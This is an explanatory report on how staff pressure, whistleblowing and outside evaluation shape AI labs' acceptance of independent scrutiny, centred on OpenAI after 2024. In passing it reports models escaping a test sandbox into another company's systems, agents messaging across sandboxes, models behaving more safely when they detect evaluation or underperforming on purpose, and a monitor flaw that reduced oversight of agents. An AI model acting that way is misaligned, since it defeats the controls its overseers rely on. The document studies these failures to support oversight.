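# How employees, researchers and competition for talent press AI labs to accept independent scrutiny

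## What is independent scrutiny of an AI lab, and how can staff bring it about?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Independent scrutiny of a lab means any examination of its models or safety practices by people it does not employ. This ranges from two weeks of test questions to outsiders working in the lab's offices. For most of the industry's history, the labs have decided for themselves how much scrutiny to allow. Employees, former employees and researchers whom the labs want to hire have tried to push the labs to allow more.

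The case for independent scrutiny starts from a conflict of interest, because a lab decides whether its own product is safe enough to release while racing its rivals to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that managers in that position may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. (The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.) Universities might once have done the checking, but they have fallen too far behind in computing power. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the models that used the most computing power for their time, the share built by academic groups fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics who cannot afford to train a comparable model can study only what a lab lets them see.

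### Who examines the labs

A handful of specialist organisations now carry out most independent scrutiny of AI labs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures, among other things, how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research (2024) concentrates on "deceptively aligned" systems, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. SecureBio tests models on virology. Two governments have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

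These bodies depend on the labs' goodwill for access, and labs attach conditions to it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), external testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company must review and approve what they publish. Its contracts treat even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI offers all testers payment that does not depend on their findings, though some decline it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, sets a stricter standard. It requires that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no lab own them, and that they do no other significant business with the lab they examine.

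### What each degree of scrutiny can reveal

In most outside testing so far, the evaluator has only sent prompts to a model through an interface, usually shortly before release, and studied the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this simplest form of testing black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Because it produces evidence about the actual system and anyone with the same access can repeat the test, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should accept. But nobody can try every possible input, so tests can miss rare failures and deliberately planted backdoors, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them.

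Black-box results can no longer be relied on to match how a system behaves in practice, although the same 2024 paper held that a match was guaranteed. Apollo Research describes a growing problem of "evaluation awareness", in which a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behave more safely in the test. The timing of tests also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models also change after release, and UK AISI favours repeating tests whenever a developer adds a significant new tool or feature.

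Deeper access to the model removes some of these blind spots. An evaluator with what Casper and colleagues call white-box access can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it slightly, which may bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Labs have more often granted something between ordinary use and white-box access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's written reasoning, where a tester may notice it underperforming on purpose. All of this access is to the model alone, so the evaluator still can't see who inside the company uses it, with what permissions, or whether anyone monitors that use.

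An evaluator needs documents for that: training methods, code, internal test results and records of decisions. Document review can also replace tests that outsiders lack the infrastructure to run. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI retrained it to find the worst a malicious user could do with it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks checking the method instead of repeating the experiment. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Apollo Research adds that a third party can read material too sensitive to publish and report only the conclusion. The weakness of document review is that reviewers see only what the company hands over.

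A full audit is meant to reduce that dependence. Brundage and colleagues define it as outsiders using deep access to non-public information to rigorously verify a lab's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their auditor examines the whole company, because a lab whose flagship product behaves well may also have a riskier model that only employees use. They propose four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

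| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Intentional concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
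| 3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the same paper put the best existing practice at level 1 and judged level 4 infeasible for the time being.

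Embedded evaluators are members of an outside organisation who work inside the lab for a period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the aim as access comparable to that of the lab's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

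Embedding gives evaluators access, but it does not automatically amount to more than an audit. A short visit with a narrow brief may verify less than months of document review. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in and could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a longer stay at OpenAI, with six people for four months. After the heads of several labs endorsed embedding in September 2026, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding may achieve little if the findings do not influence decisions about development.

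### Whistleblowing is something else

People who campaign for independent scrutiny often campaign for whistleblower protection too, but the two are different. Whistleblower protection lets employees report what they already know without losing their jobs or being sued. Independent scrutiny lets outsiders examine the lab for themselves. Either can exist without the other. For example, a lab could admit outside evaluators while forbidding its own staff to speak out.

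Employee reporting and outside evaluation help each other. Employees can report only what someone inside the lab has noticed, while outside evaluators can find weaknesses nobody knew about, as METR did at Anthropic. Evaluators, in turn, may never learn of a project outside their agreed scope unless an employee mentions it. Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected whistleblowing channels among the safeguards against a company that withholds information from its auditors. Charnock and colleagues observe that staff may casually tell an onsite reviewer about concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the things that could make developers nervous about embedding reviewers, which suggests that such conversations are valuable. A lab that accepts either employee reporting or outside evaluation has not necessarily accepted the other.

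### Exit, voice and the value of scarce people

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic ways people respond when they think their organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers.

Staff can voice concerns privately or publicly. An employee who argues with her manager risks little and can explain exactly what she wants, but management can ignore her, and outsiders will rarely learn of the conversation. An open letter is harder to ignore. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed one against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The same year, staff fought a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and two of them complained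 of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their complaint is a good argument for asking for outside scrutiny, because a standing check would spare employees from having to discover and fight each project themselves.

Exit also takes two forms, resigning and declining to join. A researcher who resigns takes her skills away from the lab, perhaps to a rival. If she doesn't say why, the lab learns only that she has left, so the resignations that matter most for scrutiny tend to be those the researcher explains. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, may prevent her from doing so. A refusal to join is even less visible. Besiroglu and colleagues note that recruiting puts some pressure on companies to accommodate academics' interests, but that companies can instead attract them with salaries, computing power and private data. A subtler influence may be the wish for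 peers' approval, which scholars of organisations call legitimacy.

A lab that loses its most worried safety researchers could also face less internal pressure afterwards. The people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, and those who remain may be less inclined to complain.

Belfield attributes employees' influence over managers to bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. A lab cannot run for long with very few staff, and replacements are hard to find. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Estimates of the whole field's talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. Those who can train a frontier model, or test one for deception, must be a small fraction of that, plausibly a few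 hundred at any one lab. They can find well-paid work elsewhere within weeks, and some people in the field do leave on principle. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a job over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) largely repeats Belfield's reasoning, some of which now looks dated. Belfield listed the lack of unions and the spread of non-disclosure agreements as weaknesses, and he expected universities to turn out more specialists. But he did not consider that labs would use their own models to automate parts of AI research, as Charnock and colleagues say they increasingly do. A researcher's threat to leave carries less weight to the extent that a model can do their work.

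### Four tests of cause

Laws, customers, accidents and rivals also push labs to admit evaluators, so a lab that admits them after its staff demanded it may have done so for other reasons. Four questions help to tell these causes apart.

If a lab changes its practice years after the pressure, it is doubtful that the pressure caused the change. The link can also be doubtful when the change comes within days, because embedding outsiders in a lab takes vetting, contracts and secure equipment, and a lab that announces it overnight was probably already preparing it.

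A match between what people asked for and what a lab changed is evidence that their demands influenced the lab, and the evidence is stronger when the matching details are unusual. A general promise of "more transparency" is weak evidence because it matches almost any demand.

One sign that pressure influenced a decision is that the people who made it named the pressure as a reason. Private records from the time are better evidence of this than later speeches, because executives may credit the pressure to flatter staff they hope to keep, or deny that it swayed them to avoid encouraging more pressure.

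The most telling of the four questions is whether labs under less pressure did the same. If they did, the cause is more likely something common to all the labs. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because labs hire from the same small pool of people, and one lab may act to prevent a revolt like one it saw at another.

Calder is an invented AI lab. In January, a large government customer tells Calder and two rivals that it will buy only from labs with outside testing. In March, 200 Calder employees sign a letter asking management to let an outside team check the company's safety claims against internal records and publish its findings. Six weeks later, Calder announces that evaluators will test its next model through an interface for two weeks, under a confidentiality agreement. The chief executive says the letter persuaded her. That same month, the two rivals, whose staff have signed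 no letter, announce almost identical arrangements.

The timing is consistent with the letter having caused the testing, and the chief executive credits the letter, though she has good reason to please the signatories. But staff wanted Calder to open its internal records and let the evaluators publish their findings, and it did neither. Two labs without a letter also accepted testing, which is stronger evidence against the letter's influence. The customer probably caused the testing, and the letter at most sped it up. If Calder alone had also opened its records and let the evaluators publish, the customer would still explain the testing, but the letter would be the best explanation for the other two changes.

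## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for?

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had backed the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier. He left without publicly criticising anyone. Jan Leike resigned shortly afterwards and wrote on X that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and the following week Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation over similar concerns.

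Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left that spring and risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed to all "advanced AI companies".

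### Who signed

Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only one of the seven working at a frontier lab at the time. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there.

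Only 13 people signed the "right to warn" letter, compared with about 3,000 Google employees who signed the Project Maven letter. Eight of the 13 had already left their labs, so only five could still withhold their labour. The group's influence had to come from publicity, which three eminent endorsers helped to attract. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the founding work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

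### The four principles

The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles. To see what each would change, suppose a researcher learns that her lab, to meet a launch date, cut short its tests of whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Under the first principle, the lab would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. A researcher who had left could tell a journalist that the lab rushes its safety tests and still keep the shares she had earned. The lab could still forbid her to criticise its finances or her old boss. A current employee with unvested shares would gain little from this principle, because she would lose those shares if the lab dismissed her.

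Under the second principle, the lab would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff could report concerns to the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". For the anonymity to be verifiable, staff would need some way to check that nobody could trace them. A promise from the legal department not to look up the sender would hardly be enough. Reports would also reach people who do not answer to the executives who set launch dates.

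The third principle would let staff raise concerns about risk openly with the public, the board, regulators and the independent organisation, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. While still employed, the researcher could publish a signed essay arguing that the lab tests too little. The signatories also wanted labs to "support a culture of open criticism", which is much harder to check than a clause in a contract.

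The fourth principle, which goes furthest, is that the lab would not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. If the board and the regulator both ignored the researcher, she could release the results of the shortened tests. The letter accepts that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public, which gives a lab that fears leaks a reason to build the process quickly. But the letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a lab and its critic would probably disagree about both.

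### A channel for reports, with no outside testing

None of the four principles would let an outsider test a model. The independent organisation would receive whatever employees chose to send it, but would gain no right to query a model, read internal files or interview staff.

Yet the signatories' complaint would also have supported a demand for external evaluation. They wrote that labs hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are, and that labs had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Instead of audits, they asked that people who already had the information be free to share it. Because the letter asked for something other than what labs later did, it is weak evidence for why labs admitted evaluators. At most it helped to spread the idea that an expert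 body outside both the lab and the government should hear about risks.

### Are staff among the few who can hold labs to account?

The signatories argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that specially designed corporate structures do not remove them. As long as government oversight remains ineffective, they wrote, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements stop those employees from taking their concerns outside the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, whereas many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn disputes the legal point, arguing that exceptions in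 about 45 US states should already cover a valid warning of catastrophe. He may be right, but an employee who relied on those exceptions could lose her job if a court disagreed.

Staff know things that a tester cannot learn from a model, such as which tests managers dropped, which warnings they overruled and which models run only inside the company. They can also notice problems early. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, an OpenAI team saw in May 2026 that AI agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. That was two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

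However, the team did not understand the significance of what it saw. An outside evaluator who has studied several labs' systems might recognise a danger that employees mistake for a glitch. Evaluators can also produce measurements that others can check, while an employee may have only her own account of a meeting.

Outsiders also sometimes break the news first. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. The signatories would reply that staff stay silent because they lack protection, and fear of dismissal probably does explain some of the silence. But protecting staff who speak up does not give anyone the job of looking for problems.

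### The labs' replies and the trade-secret objection

The Washington Times (2024) could not reach OpenAI for comment on the letter, but noted that the company already promoted an Integrity Line for reporting concerns anonymously. OpenAI had opened the line in April 2024, two months before the letter.

The labs' main objection to whistleblower protection has been that it could expose trade secrets. According to the technology news site The Information (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs made this argument when lobbying against laws that included such protection. In a January 2026 statement, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and it also cites national security as a reason for this ban.

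The signatories had tried to answer this objection in advance. They made open criticism conditional on protecting trade secrets, and they accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. That answer is good enough for most warnings, because a person can say that a lab skipped a test without explaining how it trained the model.

Disclosure is difficult when the secret is itself dangerous. For example, publishing the details of a flaw in the software that monitors a lab's AI agents could help an attacker. But labs already show this kind of material to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements, so they could let staff send it to an independent expert body on similar terms. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument against some public disclosures, but a poor reason to block confidential reports to such a body.

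### Which principles the labs have met

Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic (2024) that large technology companies were very unlikely to accept the terms of such letters and enforce them. She has been partly right. OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier lab, and expanded it to 13 pages in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by summer 2026.

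The letter was only one possible cause of these changes. OpenAI published its policy after the outcry over its exit contracts. By the time Anthropic published its own, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch co-leads, had been campaigning for publication since July, and California had just passed a law requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) therefore seems too generous in crediting Anthropic with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

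The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the labs, using evidence gathered up to early June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gives zero where it has no information. Four of the items are similar to the letter's demands.

| Lab | Safety exceptions to gagging agreements | Anonymous two-way reporting | Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | Protection for going to the media as a last resort | Average of all 29 items |
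|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Google | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Google's high scores should be read with caution because they come from its own answers to the institute's survey, about a policy that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI's zero for two-way anonymity is hard to reconcile with its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lets the company ask an anonymous reporter questions through the Integrity Line without learning who they are. Meta's average has more than doubled from the 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), but the increase does not come from these four columns.

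Of the letter's demands, labs have come closest to meeting the one for freedom to criticise a company after leaving it. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI has dropped the rule that tied vested equity to silence, and it told the institute that it now uses non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases where the promise is mutual. Meta is still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops her from promoting her memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute is not mainly about AI, but it could easily deter Meta researchers from voicing doubts about a model.

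No lab has shown that it runs the full anonymous process the signatories described. Reports to Anthropic's hotline go through an outside company's software to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Reports to OpenAI's hotline go to its Compliance team, which can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. Neither hotline sends reports to an independent expert organisation. OpenAI tells staff that they may contact outside authorities without notifying the company, but it lists only government bodies.

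OpenAI also handles safety concerns less formally than reports of ordinary misconduct. Someone who reports fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people, and usually an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, the Compliance team asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, a process OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". The researcher in the invented case might learn only that the right executives knew about the shortened tests and approved the launch.

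Even so, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. AIWI counts eight of its 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeal process and no clear evidence that the Compliance team is independent of executives.

Protection for people who publish confidential information as a last resort is still rare. Anthropic scored zero on the assessment item closest to this protection. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. It mentions possible protection for going to the media only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law grants such protection in limited circumstances.

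On a culture of open criticism, the institute's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They found no publicly reported retaliation case at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

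Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three dispute this. According to Koch et al., one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI was protecting confidential information or punishing the researchers for being open. If Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for contact with the kind of organisation that the letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to approach.

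AIWI's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* quotes an anonymous employee who expects that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it surveyed, so it is unclear how common this fear is. But a dismissal at least becomes public, while someone who quietly loses interesting work after making a report would have trouble proving why, and outside scorecards would probably miss it.

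## What did OpenAI change after its safety staff left in 2024?

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism and a week before the "right to warn" letter. By the end of October it had strengthened the committee, agreed to show new models to a US government institute, published its policy on raising concerns and promised to seek more outside testing. It also pointed critics to a reporting hotline it had opened that spring. Of these measures, only the strengthened committee had the power to delay a release.

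| Measure | Date | Who does the checking | Power over a release | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity Line (hotline) | March or April 2024 | Management | None | Still running |
| Safety and Security Committee, first version | 28 May 2024 | Directors and senior staff, including Altman | None; advises the full board | Replaced in September 2024 |
| Agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | 29 August 2024 | Government | None; gives feedback | Institute continues under a new name |
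| Safety and Security Committee, second version | 16 September 2024 | Board members from outside management | Can delay a launch | Survives, now under OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Promise of more independent testing | 16 September 2024 | Independent outsiders | None | Outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI |
| Raising Concerns Policy | October 2024 | Management | None | Replaced by a longer version in January 2026 |

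### A committee that included the chief executive

Six of the committee's first nine members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). The other three were outside directors, including the chair, Bret Taylor. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes, after which it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman also sat on the board, so he would help write the recommendations and decide whether to adopt them, even though his company was accused of putting products ahead of safety.

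Internal review was not new either. A week earlier, in a statement for the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI (2024) had described a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff that already examined reports on a model's abilities before release.

The departures probably prompted the committee, as the timing suggests. A board can create a committee at a single meeting, so OpenAI need not have planned it before the departures. OpenAI's announcement instead tied the committee to the start of training for its next frontier model. But the company had trained earlier frontier models without forming such a committee, and no rival lab appears to have formed one that spring. A spokesperson also said that OpenAI knew of the criticism from former employees, expected more and was working to address the concerns, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. The departures had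 little influence on the committee's design, however, since a panel made up mostly of OpenAI's own managers was a poor answer to Leike's complaint.

### Staff warnings reach Congress

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. An OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week, according to a later Post story in the Press Herald (2024). A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

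OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is more reassuring, reporting that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested early versions for months while staff had only a week for the formal tests of catastrophic risk. In that case, OpenAI rushed the tests that mattered most to the decision to release.

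The Post's report soon prompted questions from Congress. On 22 July, following the employees' warnings, four Democratic senators and one independent sent Altman twelve questions, as The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) recounts. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, they asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. They also asked whether the company planned to bring such experts into its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee", and whether it would let government agencies test its next foundation model before deployment.

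Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He pointed to the new committee, the hotline and the outside experts who had assessed GPT-4o. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he also repeated a pledge to devote 20% of computing resources to safety research over several years. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kwon maintained that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company, not just for the Superalignment team. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model.

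That same day, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, demanded documents showing that OpenAI's contracts did not stop staff from talking to regulators. Grassley cited the "right to warn" letter and the reports about GPT-4o. His office had already asked for records of the company's employment agreements, but OpenAI had not yet supplied them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked more searching questions in a letter on 8 August (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, who could veto a release, who could overrule that veto, and whether the AI Safety Institute would be able to delay or halt a model. They had in mind a 2022 test in India, when Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, which Microsoft at first denied. OpenAI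 does not appear to have published any figures for the hotline since, but it soon said more about who could delay a release.

### Altman leaves the committee

The committee's review led to a new board oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, said that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the five staff members from the earlier committee were not on the new one, and Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the changes were big.

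Company leaders would now brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. Together with the full board, it could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. It would also approve the framework that set the criteria for a launch.

These directors do not report to Altman, which makes them more independent than the first committee. But they are still directors of the company they oversee, and most of what they know about a model comes from the company's executives and safety teams. If those teams ran a weak test, a committee that saw only the results might not notice. An outside evaluator who could rerun the test would be more likely to notice the weakness.

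OpenAI's changes to this committee matched critics' requests more closely than any of its other measures did. In July the senators had asked about independent experts on the committee, and in August Warren and Trahan had asked who could veto a release. By mid-September an academic expert chaired the committee, and it could delay launches. The senators' letter relied on press reports, which relied heavily on current and former staff. Employees may therefore have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by prompting reporters and then legislators to ask questions that the company found hard to ignore.

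Pressure on OpenAI in particular is the best explanation for its decisions to remove Altman from the committee and to let the committee delay a model. OpenAI had not promised either change in May, and no other lab appears to have made a similar one that summer. But it had promised in May to publish the outcome of the 90-day review, so it would have announced something around then anyway, and it credited the changes to the review without mentioning its critics. The public record also does not show how much of the influence came from staff and how much from Congress.

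### The government gets early access

The agreement Altman had mentioned came on 29 August. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute, then part of the Commerce Department, would receive major new models before and after public release. It would study their abilities and risks and suggest safety improvements.

The agreement brought in a checker that OpenAI did not control, but the checker lacked the power that Warren and Trahan had asked about. NIST's announcement mentions feedback and joint research, but no authority to delay or halt a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreement was also not legally binding. If the institute had found a dangerous ability the day before a launch, it could have warned OpenAI but not required the company to delay.

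Staff pressure doesn't explain this measure well, because Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement on the same day without a comparable revolt. Both companies had reasons to cooperate with the government. NIST linked the agreements to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to the labs' voluntary commitments to the White House. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) notes that they came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. A company hoping to avoid strict rules could present voluntary testing as an alternative.

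The agreement closely matches the senators' request for government testing, but Altman said that OpenAI's team "has been working" on it, so the talks may have begun before the request. At most, the senators probably led OpenAI to announce the agreement sooner.

### A hotline that came first and a policy that came later

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line before the May departures, so the company's critics cannot claim that those departures led to it. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had introduced the line in March 2024, while OpenAI now gives the date as April. It more likely came from the governance overhaul after Altman's return as chief executive. That overhaul reportedly also brought an audit committee and a new policy on conflicts of interest.

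The Raising Concerns Policy is more likely to reflect staff influence. AIWI links its publication to the outcry over OpenAI's exit contracts, though Warren and Trahan had also asked for copies of the employee handbook two months earlier. No other frontier lab published such a policy for more than a year, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to its own scandal.

The policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in October 2024 offered little to staff worried about safety. That version treated an AI safety problem as potential misconduct only if it broke a law, a regulation or a company policy (OpenAI, 2024). Staff could still object to a launch that broke no rule, but the company would refer the objection to "the appropriate teams who have responsibility for oversight". If a researcher thought OpenAI had cut its bioweapons tests short, for example, her complaint might have gone back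 to the people who had approved the shorter tests. The company also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves.

The January 2026 revision went further by accepting any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, and it lists gaps in launch processes as an example (OpenAI, 2026). Staff now have a possible route to people who can stop a release, because the Compliance team can choose to refer a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees can also write to the committee directly, as the three safety researchers did before OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026. The revision cites California's new law on frontier AI, so legislation is at least as plausible a cause as the departures of 2024.

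### A vague promise of more outside testing

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI also said it would "explore more opportunities for independent testing of our systems" and was already developing work with outside safety organisations. It set no date or minimum amount of testing, and it gave the testers no right to publish their findings or stop a release.

The promise fits the senators' question about independent experts, but it is too general to show much about what prompted it. OpenAI was also already doing some of what it promised. It says it had supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4 launched in 2023. It later widened this work, and for GPT-5, outside evaluators examined the model's ability to act alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks.

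By November 2026 the company had gone well beyond the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Pressure from the 2024 departures is a weak explanation for this change, because the announcement came more than two years later and after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Teams that OpenAI closed

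While OpenAI was adding oversight at the top, it was breaking up some of the staff teams that focused on risk. In October 2024, a month after it restructured the committee, it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how well the company and the wider world were prepared for very capable AI. This was the second such team OpenAI had lost in five months. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left and later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

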